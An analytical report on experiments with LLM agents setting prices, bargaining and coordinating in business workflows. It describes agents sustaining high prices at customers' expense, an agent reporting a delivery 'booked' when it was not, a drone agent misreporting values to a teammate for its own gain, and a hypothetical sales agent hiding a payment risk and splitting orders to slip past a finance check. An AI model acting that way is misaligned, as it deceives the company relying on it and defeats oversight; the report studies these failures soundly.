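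It's harder to show that fear of retaliation kept the prices up. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewound the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was higher by 0.039 on average, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive price and the joint-profit price. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered the price by about as much. An agent's notes therefore do affect the price it sets. But on its own, GPT-4 mentioned price wars in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in its plans.

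The agents' responses to each other were also mild. With the warning about profitability, when one firm cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its price by about 0.01 in the next round. The response faded over later rounds and totaled about 0.02. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments, but an agent that copies part of its rival's price changes would produce the same pattern. The response is also far too weak to make undercutting unprofitable. The estimate may understate how the agents would have reacted to a large cut, because it averages over ordinary rounds in which such cuts may have been rare.

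In another test, Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. If only fear of future retaliation stops an agent from undercutting, caring less about the future should lower prices. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without that instruction. Fish and colleagues take this as evidence that the high prices are robust. The result also casts some doubt on retaliation as the explanation, although the instruction didn't specify how much to discount the future, and a small discount needn't change a rational seller's price.

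### High prices that don't help the sellers

Lee ran the four-firm market with the cheapest model from each of four companies. For each combination of models, Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds each. Lee measured collusion by the sellers' profits, with 0% being the profit at the competitive price of 1.33 and 100% the profit at 2.05. The table covers markets in which all four firms used the same model.

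| Model | Average price | Collusion score | Markets where prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5 nano charged the highest prices and earned the least. In 14 of its 20 markets, prices drifted up to around 3.00, where few customers still buy. Sellers and customers were both worse off than at the competitive price, so this was a coordination failure, though a regulator who looked only at prices would have mistaken it for collusion.

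An agent's own explanation can be just as misleading. In four of the Gemini markets, all the firms opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned by competing. Any firm could have earned far more by cutting its price, but the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

The Claude markets look more like collusion, because prices settled and the sellers profited. But Lee found little retaliation after that. When a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Claude firms lowered their own price in the next round only 18% of the time and Gemini firms 22%. Both had responded about half the time in the first 30 rounds. Those early responses may have taught firms not to undercut, but the high prices may also have lasted because the agents stopped changing them.

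An agent that doesn't respond can earn less than one that keeps adjusting. In markets with two Gemini firms and two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms kept the market price up, while the DeepSeek firms charged slightly less (1.79 against 1.85) and got most of the benefit. The DeepSeek firms scored 87% on Lee's profit measure, compared with 59% for the Gemini firms.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent high prices. The average score was 31% across all the mixed markets and 40% when all four firms used the same model, but the difference could be due to chance. Prices were near the competitive level in half of the markets that contained one firm of each model, but most of those markets never settled. The models are small and do little or no reasoning before they answer, and Lee expects the ranking to change as companies release new models.

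### Telling collusion from failure to find the price

Struski and colleagues object that prices above the competitive level are evidence of collusion only if honest agents would have reached that level. In their own market, for example, GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above $2.00 and its sellers mostly lowered their asks by a cent at a time, but its impatient buyers can explain both the high prices and the completed trades.

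They direct this objection at *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), which counts repeated one-cent cuts as a possible signal between colluding sellers. In that study, five buyers each valued a lot of metal at $100 and five sellers each valued it at $80. Sellers in groups that could message each other wrote more about coordinating and asked for higher prices than sellers in groups that couldn't, above the $90 that the researchers treat as the competitive price.

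That benchmark is doubtful. At any price between $80 and $100, five buyers want to buy and five sellers want to sell, so every price in that range is competitive. A price of $90 just divides the gain equally, and a seller that gets $92 may simply have bargained well.

The messages didn't clearly increase the sellers' earnings either. Over 30 rounds, sellers with GPT-4.1 earned $451 when they could send messages and $613 when they couldn't, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be zero or reversed. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, which implies about 43 and 79 trades respectively, out of a possible 150. Trying to collude may have made both sides miss profitable trades. The messages are still better evidence of intent than any price, because sellers who discuss keeping prices up are at least trying to collude.

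In another version, sellers received a message from the chief executive threatening them with decommissioning if their margins fell. The average price rose to $96.26, and Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as stronger collusion. But sellers also learned from the message that management was tracking the average price of completed trades, so a seller acting alone could have improved that score by accepting only the most expensive deals.

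Some observations are more informative than the price itself about why sellers charge above the competitive price. The table shows what one would expect to see if sellers were colluding through fear of retaliation, and what one would expect if they were just bad at finding the competitive price.

| Observation | Collusion | Failure to find the price |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profits | Above the competitive level | Often no higher, sometimes lower |
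| Prices over time | Settle at a profitable level | Drift, or stick wherever they started |
| One seller is made to cut its price | Rivals cut too, then return to the old price | Rivals ignore the cut or follow it without returning |
| A rival's price is fixed and can't respond | The seller undercuts it | The seller still doesn't undercut |
| Sellers know that this is the last round | They undercut each other | Nothing changes |
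| The agents switch between buying and selling | Prices favour whichever side can collude | Prices favour the side that concedes less |

No single row is decisive. For example, sellers can earn high profits by luck if they start at a profitable price and never change it. The tests with a fixed rival or a known last round would be especially useful, because they remove the threat of retaliation without changing the agent's other habits.

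Judged this way, Fish and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of collusion than either double auction. Their sellers earned more than they would have under competition, at the customers' expense. When GPT-4 had no competitor, it came within 1% of the maximum profit in nearly every round after the first 100, in all three runs. That makes incompetence a less likely explanation, although finding the best price alone is easier than finding it against a rival that keeps changing its own. It is unclear whether the agents avoided cutting prices because they expected retaliation or because they saw no reason to change a profitable price.

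Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collusion. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without a person having designed it. By that definition, even GPT-5 nano's unprofitable prices might count. Competition law usually applies a much narrower definition that requires an agreement. Customers overpay either way, but a ban on agreements wouldn't help them if the sellers' agents never made one.

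### A town where prices hardly moved

Prices can also be wrong because nobody changes them. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 AI agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to each other. Some owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages.

The researchers compared separate two-week runs with few and many tourists. With 12 times as many arrivals, business revenue was 4.6 times as high. About 50% more businesses made a sale, and those that did took in about three times as much each. Wages were only 3% higher, which could easily be chance. In both conditions, owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices on their menus.

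Economists would normally expect higher demand to raise both prices and wages. The owners kept prices steady when they could probably have charged tourists more, which is the opposite of colluding to keep prices high. Wages were 90% of revenue in the quiet runs and 20% in the busy ones, so the owners still kept most of the extra money.

The agents seem to have paid little attention to prices. In a typical run, only about 18 of their roughly 28,000 actions set a price. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, every agent had to choose a price in every round. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but haven't tested whether this would help.

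They also acknowledge that the simulation itself made prices sticky, because every business started with a fixed menu. Few real cafés would reprint their menus within two weeks, and many could serve more tourists without raising prices or wages. The experiment shows that AI agents may leave a price alone unless something prompts them to reconsider it, but not that they would do so for months while customers queued outside.

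## Workflows shared by several agents: missing awareness or poor design

Sellers may profit when their agents keep prices too high. But when a company's own agents fail to coordinate, the company bears the loss, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem. It can use agents that better track what information the other agents have and what they will do, or it can redesign the workflow so that this tracking isn't needed.

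### One order, four failures

Suppose a customer emails to order 500 pumps at "€90 a pair" and needs them by Friday. The factory can make that date only if a shipment of seals arrives on Wednesday. The sales agent knows this and promises Friday anyway, but it tells the stock agent only "500 pumps, Friday". The stock agent can see that the seals are late, but it doesn't know that the order depends on them.

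When the sales agent and the stock agent finally learn of the shortage, each buys 250 pumps from another manufacturer. The company needed only 250, so it now has 250 too many. The stock agent then tries to book a lorry. The haulier's system never replies, but the agent reports "delivery booked" and the finance agent sends the invoice.

The finance agent reads "€90 a pair" as €90 a pump, so it bills €45,000 instead of €22,500. A reviewing agent built on the same model compares the invoice with the customer's email but misreads the price in the same way, so it approves the invoice.

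| Failure | What a more aware agent would do | A rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost assumption | Realise that the stock agent doesn't know the condition, and mention it | Every promised date must list its conditions |
| Duplicated work | Consider that a colleague may also reorder, and ask first | Only the stock agent may reorder |
| False confirmation | Realise that the finance agent will rely on the word "booked" | A booking needs the haulier's reference number |
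| Check that repeats the error | Expect a similar model to misread the same words | A program compares the invoice with the agreed total |

Each failure could be fixed with either better awareness or better rules, so knowing what went wrong doesn't settle which the company needs. Rules have an advantage in the second row because, without them, if each agent expects the other to reorder, neither does, and the customer is still 250 pumps short.

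### Five hand-offs at 95%

Suppose an order passes through five hand-offs and each goes right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five go right about 77% of the time (0.95^5). For 95% of orders to get through without an error, each hand-off would have to go right about 99% of the time.

Agents that share a model probably don't make independent errors, because if one misreads an oddly worded email, the others are likely to misread it too. The share of orders that get through without an error would be 95% if the errors always fell on the same orders, and 75% if no order had more than one. Sharing a model can therefore make a chain of hand-offs more reliable than the simple calculation suggests, as long as each agent is as accurate as before.

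The danger is that a reviewing agent may miss the same errors that the agent it checks makes. Suppose the finance agent misreads 5% of orders. If an independent reviewer misses 5% of those errors, 0.25% of all orders get a wrong invoice. If the reviewer shares the finance agent's habits and misses 60% of the errors, 3% of orders get a wrong invoice, which is 12 times as many.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading each other's. Among the debates that ended in a wrong answer, teams built on one model had fewer communication problems than teams that mixed models, but they failed more often to correct a mistake. The researchers suggest that agents built on the same model coordinate easily but share blind spots.

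### What the catalogues of failures can establish

Most research on these failures starts from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They studied traces, the records of what agents wrote and did during a task. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises it, MAST sorts 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software kits for building groups of agents, into 14 types of failure. The types form three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines as follows:

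- **System design:** agents break the specification of their task or role, or nothing specifies when the work should end.
- **Misalignment between agents:** a conversation restarts or drifts off the task, or an agent ignores what another one contributed.
- **Task verification:** nobody checks a result properly, or the check itself is wrong.

The missing condition about the seals belongs in the second group. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists this type as "information withholding" and defines it as a failure to share critical data. It doesn't require bad intent. The approved invoice belongs in the third group.

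Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed". To support the same view, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite the MAST study's failure rates of 41% to 87% and its finding that 79% of failures originated in specification and coordination. They describe the failure rates as "in production", but also say that the traces came from coding, mathematics and general-purpose tasks on popular frameworks, which sounds more like testing than everyday business use.

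The 79% figure is weaker support for redesign than it looks, because failures are labeled by where they appeared, and the best fix may lie elsewhere. Ignoring another agent's message is a coordination failure, for example, but a more capable model might have read the message properly under the same rules.

A catalogue of failed runs also can't show which errors matter, because successful runs may contain the same ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's error types to both failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so repetition is probably a normal part of exploring a problem. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones, and this gap was also large for two other models.

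Pitre and colleagues similarly compared failed debates with 500 successful ones, and found at least one error in 91% of the successes. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer can't have recovered from every mistake. The timing of the errors is more informative. Reasoning errors were most common in the first round, and consensus problems increased in the second, when agents first saw each other's answers.

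MAST also leaves out much of what goes wrong around the agents. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures from 229 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. By their mapping, 63% of these failures had no counterpart in MAST. Failures most often arose while an agent was using a tool or carrying out an action. For example, an agent may keep retrying a request because it ignores the error message or because the outside service has changed. The two cases look alike to a user, but the first needs a limit on retries and the second needs a repair to the connection.

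The 63% doesn't measure how many coordination failures MAST missed, because Li and colleagues also included agents working alone, and they acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination. Programmers are also more likely to report faults they can see. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal, as with the lorry that nobody booked, so coordination failures may be less common in GitHub reports than in practice. Several language models judging the causes of the same failures sometimes disagreed.

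### The cost of splitting a task between two agents

An experiment gives a cleaner test than a catalogue because researchers can give one agent the same task that two agents failed. For *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed 32 puzzles and tested 11 models from seven companies on them. In one version, a single agent received all the information and had one chance to revise its answer. In another, two copies of the model each received only part of the information and had to exchange messages to solve the puzzle, because neither part was enough alone. They ran each combination of model, puzzle and version 50 times and scored answers from 0 to 1.

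Two agents scored 28% lower on average than one agent with all the information. Sun and colleagues also tested one agent that received both partial descriptions, still separate and in the same form the pair had received, to see whether the difficulty was in combining them.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete information | One agent, both parts | Two agents, one part each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through mazes and maps | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
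| Relationships, such as family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single agent had little trouble combining the parts. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to combine them together.

The loss depended heavily on the model. The weakest models lost about half their score, while a single GPT-5 agent scored 0.99 and a pair scored 0.93. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than one agent. Companies have released stronger models since, so the average loss of 28% is probably too high for a company that uses the best models.

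A capable partner also made up for much of a weaker agent's poor performance. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, while a pair of GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which agent spoke first. Two copies of GPT-5 scored higher still, so a company that uses a cheaper model for one agent in a chain may get less value from the others.

### How the conversations went wrong

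Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations, grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and arranged these in four stages.

**Grounding** means stating only facts that come from one of the two parts. In a street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped the rows and columns of its own map and reported walls that didn't exist. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two agents agreed on a route based on them.

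**Querying** means asking the partner for a specific missing fact. Two GPT-4o mini agents each had six clues to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing clues and drawing conclusions, never asked each other anything, and got one of 12 answers right.

**Integration** means writing down the combined facts before deciding. Two DeepSeek V4 Pro agents in a maze skipped this step: they agreed on the first move and then ended the conversation.

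**Re-derivation** means the other agent works through the answer again before accepting it. In another maze, a DeepSeek agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route across that square and declared the task finished before its partner could respond.

About two thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of these steps, and 13% had all four but still failed. Sun and colleagues call the sequence a cascade, but the order of the steps doesn't prove that missing one causes the next failure. A weak model may miss several for the same reason.

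### Whether agents track what a colleague knows

Querying is the most direct test of awareness, because an agent asks a useful question only if it realises that its partner may have the answer. A missing question was the only fault in about 14% of the failed conversations. Sun and colleagues say that the instructions explained how the information was split, so each agent could have known that the other had information it lacked. Like the informed agents in the car sales, they may have known about their counterpart but not used that knowledge.

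The invented walls have a different cause. The agent misread its own map, and even a perfect understanding of its partner would not have corrected that. The partner could have caught the mistake by asking where the walls came from, but a rule requiring a source for every claim could also have exposed it.

Sun and colleagues tried such rules, instructing agents to give a source for each figure, ask one specific question early on, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before finishing. Together, the four instructions recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Leaving out one instruction at a time shows which ones mattered most.

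| Instructions | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% |
| Without combining the facts | 36% |
| Without giving sources | 28% |
| Without asking a question | 18% |
| Without recomputing | 10% |

On these figures, the duty to recompute helped most, followed by the duty to ask. The margins of error are wide, and the ranking changed with the type of puzzle. Failing to ask hurt most on the constraint puzzles, where each agent held facts the other could learn only by asking. The pump order is more like those puzzles than like a maze.

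The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 0.079 points in their main results, but elsewhere they give average scores of 0.402 before and 0.439 after, a gain of 0.037, which is less than half as large. The instructions shortened conversations from 18 turns to 16, but agents wrote 43% more text, which adds expense and takes time.

Missing awareness therefore explains part of the loss, and a simple procedure can replace some of that awareness. An agent that must ask a question in its second message doesn't need to notice that it lacks information. It still needs to choose a useful question, and it may choose badly if it has a poor idea of what its colleague knows.

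### The same agents in five layouts

If poor design is the main problem, the same agents should do noticeably better under some arrangements than others. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Every arrangement used the same model, tools and basic instructions. The agents could see each market's price history but couldn't search the web.

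The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Layout | How the agents work | Average error | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | One researches, the next analyses, the last forecasts | 0.153 | $0.36 |
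| Independent | Three forecast separately and a program averages the results | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Planner | One divides the work among specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Three criticise each other's forecasts and revise their own | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Three revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the differences in error was statistically reliable. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that they would need about 500 questions to confirm that consensus is worse than the others, and up to 2,500 to tell most of the rest apart. The differences in cost are much clearer. The pipeline cost more than three times as much as averaging independent forecasts, for an improvement that may be due to chance. No layout beat the market price alone, which every agent could already see and which had an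 error of 0.152.

One question shows how a layout can make a forecast worse. The agents were asked whether the oil price would reach a certain level in April, and it did. The agents in the pipeline gave a probability of 85%, and the independent agents and the planner gave 55–58%. The debating agents talked each other down to 12% and the consensus agents to 15%. The researchers chose this case because the layouts disagreed so strongly, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

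This experiment is a weak test of whether poor design explains the problem with the pump order. All the forecasting agents had access to the same information, so none depended on another agent to pass on a fact. The sales agent's condition about the seals has no equivalent in a forecasting task.

Pitre and colleagues compared several designs on the same questions and also found that arranging the agents differently had little effect on how often they failed. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Putting one agent in charge made the group change its mind less often but not fail less often, and increasing the team from three agents to seven did not improve results significantly. But letting agents look up relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources.

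Partly specified rules may be worse than vague ones. Huang and colleagues report that agents did well with very clear assignments, and also with very loose ones, which let them sort out the work among themselves. They did worst when instructions were moderately ambiguous and their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles. For example, if a company tells both the sales agent and the stock agent to "resolve shortages," both may order more pumps.

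### One agent with the same tools

A company might avoid hand-offs by giving one agent all the tools and information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, who found that a single agent with the same tools and documents often matches or beats a group at much lower cost. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov didn't test a single agent, so their experiment can't show whether any of the five layouts was worth using instead of one.

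Sun and colleagues' puzzle results suggest the same thing, since one agent with both parts kept 93–99% of its full score. But they chose puzzles that one agent could solve easily. A single agent might do worse if it had to handle a month of correspondence, thousands of stock records and the company's accounts. A company also may not want the agent that talks to customers to see everyone's payment history or issue refunds, and different departments may have bought their agents from different vendors.

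Merging agents looks like the first change to try unless such reasons apply. If they do, the company can still let the deciding agent read the facts at their source. For example, a stock agent that can open the sales conversation would find the condition about the seals without depending on another agent to repeat it.

### Departments with separate targets

The agents discussed so far share a goal, but departments often have different targets, which their agents inherit. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that have separate principals and private information. Some of those failures have no counterpart in MAST because they can't occur without that separation. Others have a counterpart but a different meaning, since the same act can be loyal to one principal and a failure for another. A company's departments ultimately share a principal,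 but a sales agent that answers only to the sales department is in much the same position as an agent with a separate principal.

Huang and colleagues tested whether an agent would mislead a teammate for its own benefit. In each round, a coordinator picked several squares on a map for two drones to explore. Each square was worth between −1 (a hazard) and 2. Only the first drone's agent learned the values. It had to pass them on to the second drone's agent, which then had first choice of square. Both agents had instructions to put the team's total score first and their own score second.

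The first agent misreported values in all eight four-round runs of the experiment. The share of false values ranged from 37.5% to 75% per run and averaged 56.2%. Most of the lies were small, such as reporting a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

In the first round of the researchers' published example, the first agent reported a square worth 2 as worth 0, and one worth 1 as worth 2. (The table's columns for reported and true values seem to be swapped, but the text makes clear which is which.) The second agent took the square worth 1, leaving the square worth 2 for the first. Over four rounds, the first agent collected 8 points and the second 4. With honest reports, the second agent would presumably have taken the best square each time, and the scores would have been reversed.

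The team earned the maximum total of 12 points in either case. In this example, the lies only moved points from one agent to the other, so the first agent could lie without breaking its instruction to put the team first. The experiment shows deception inside a team, but the deception wasn't a coordination failure as measured by the team's total. It would become one if the coordinator used the reports for anything else, because half of the values in the example were false.

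The experiment had no comparison group in which the first agent lacked a score of its own, so it can't show how much of the misreporting came from the private incentive. Copying errors are unlikely to explain lies that fit the agent's interest so well.

The lies worked because the first agent could predict that its teammate would choose the square with the highest reported value. This ability to predict is strategic awareness, and more of it would make the problem worse, because the agent would avoid reporting values that its teammate wouldn't believe and change only those that would alter its teammate's choice.

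The same skill helps a sales agent that wants to hide the pump customer's remark about trouble paying. Suppose the pumps cost the company €19,000 and sell for €22,500, and there is a 20% chance that the customer never pays. The company then gains €3,500 four times out of five and loses €19,000 the fifth time, an average loss of €1,000 per sale. An unsophisticated sales agent might pass the remark on out of habit, but one that understands the finance agent well knows that the remark would stop the sale and leaves it out. If it also knows that the finance agent examines only orders above €20,000, it can split the order in two.

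A more perceptive finance agent would expect this and investigate, but the company would then be paying for one agent to hide information and another to find it. If the company judged the sales agent by the profit on its orders, including losses from unpaid bills, the agent would have no reason to hide the information.

Separate rewards can also leave necessary work undone. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents had five rounds to divide up three steps of a project, which failed unless each step had exactly one agent. When the instructions vaguely asked them to consider the interests of the system, the agents failed in three of six runs. When the instructions warned that an unassigned step meant failure, they failed in one of six. The researchers then kept the warning but set a very low reward for one or two steps relative to the time they took, and the agents failed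 in five of six.

These are small numbers, but the mechanism is the same as in the double auction, where buyers and sellers each waited for the other side to give in. Each agent recognized that one of them had to take the bad step, but waited for another agent to do it. An agent that is better at predicting the others might hold out longer, but if all three hold out, the project fails. Having a manager or a program assign the steps avoids this contest.

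### Coded checks on binding steps

Some steps are hard to reverse, such as promising a date, buying stock or sending an invoice. A company can let its agents discuss these steps freely but require an ordinary program to approve them. Such a program is sometimes called a deterministic arbiter because it always returns the same result for the same data, however persuasive the agent's message is.

In the pump order, the program could withhold confirmation of Friday while a condition is still open. It could reject a second purchase against the same shortage, and look up the haulier's reference number instead of relying on the word "booked". It could also compare the invoice with a total of €22,500 that the customer has confirmed. This last check works only if the total comes from the customer, because if the program uses a price that an agent has misread, it will approve the wrong invoice.

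The experiments suggest that coded checks would help. A few lines of code would have detected that the DeepSeek agent's route ran through a wall on its own map. Warnings alone did not reliably stop Huang and colleagues' agents from exploiting a situation, and in Anthropic's shop, making the agent check costs before it quoted a price was among the most useful changes. But none of these researchers compared an order workflow with and without coded checks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

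A check is worth paying for only if the errors it catches are expensive enough. Suppose a company handles 10,000 orders a month, 5% of which contain an error. A check that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly stops 2% of the good orders will stop 400 bad orders and 190 good ones. If each stopped order takes €15 worth of an employee's time to sort out, the company spends €8,850 a month. If each error would have cost €200, the check prevents €80,000 in losses. At €10 per error, it prevents only €4,000, which is less than the company spends on it. The check breaks even at about €22 per error, so it makes sense to check invoices and purchases but not every message between agents.

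The calculation leaves out the delay to customers and the work of maintaining the rules. A program that looks up the haulier's reference adds a connection that can break, and Li and colleagues found that many failures arise where agents use outside tools. Someone must also decide what happens when a good customer asks for an exception that the rules don't allow.

A check can test only what is in the records, so an order passes if the customer mentions its money troubles in a chat that the program doesn't read. A sales agent that is still scored on the orders it wins has a reason to learn which fields the program reads and to leave bad news out of them.
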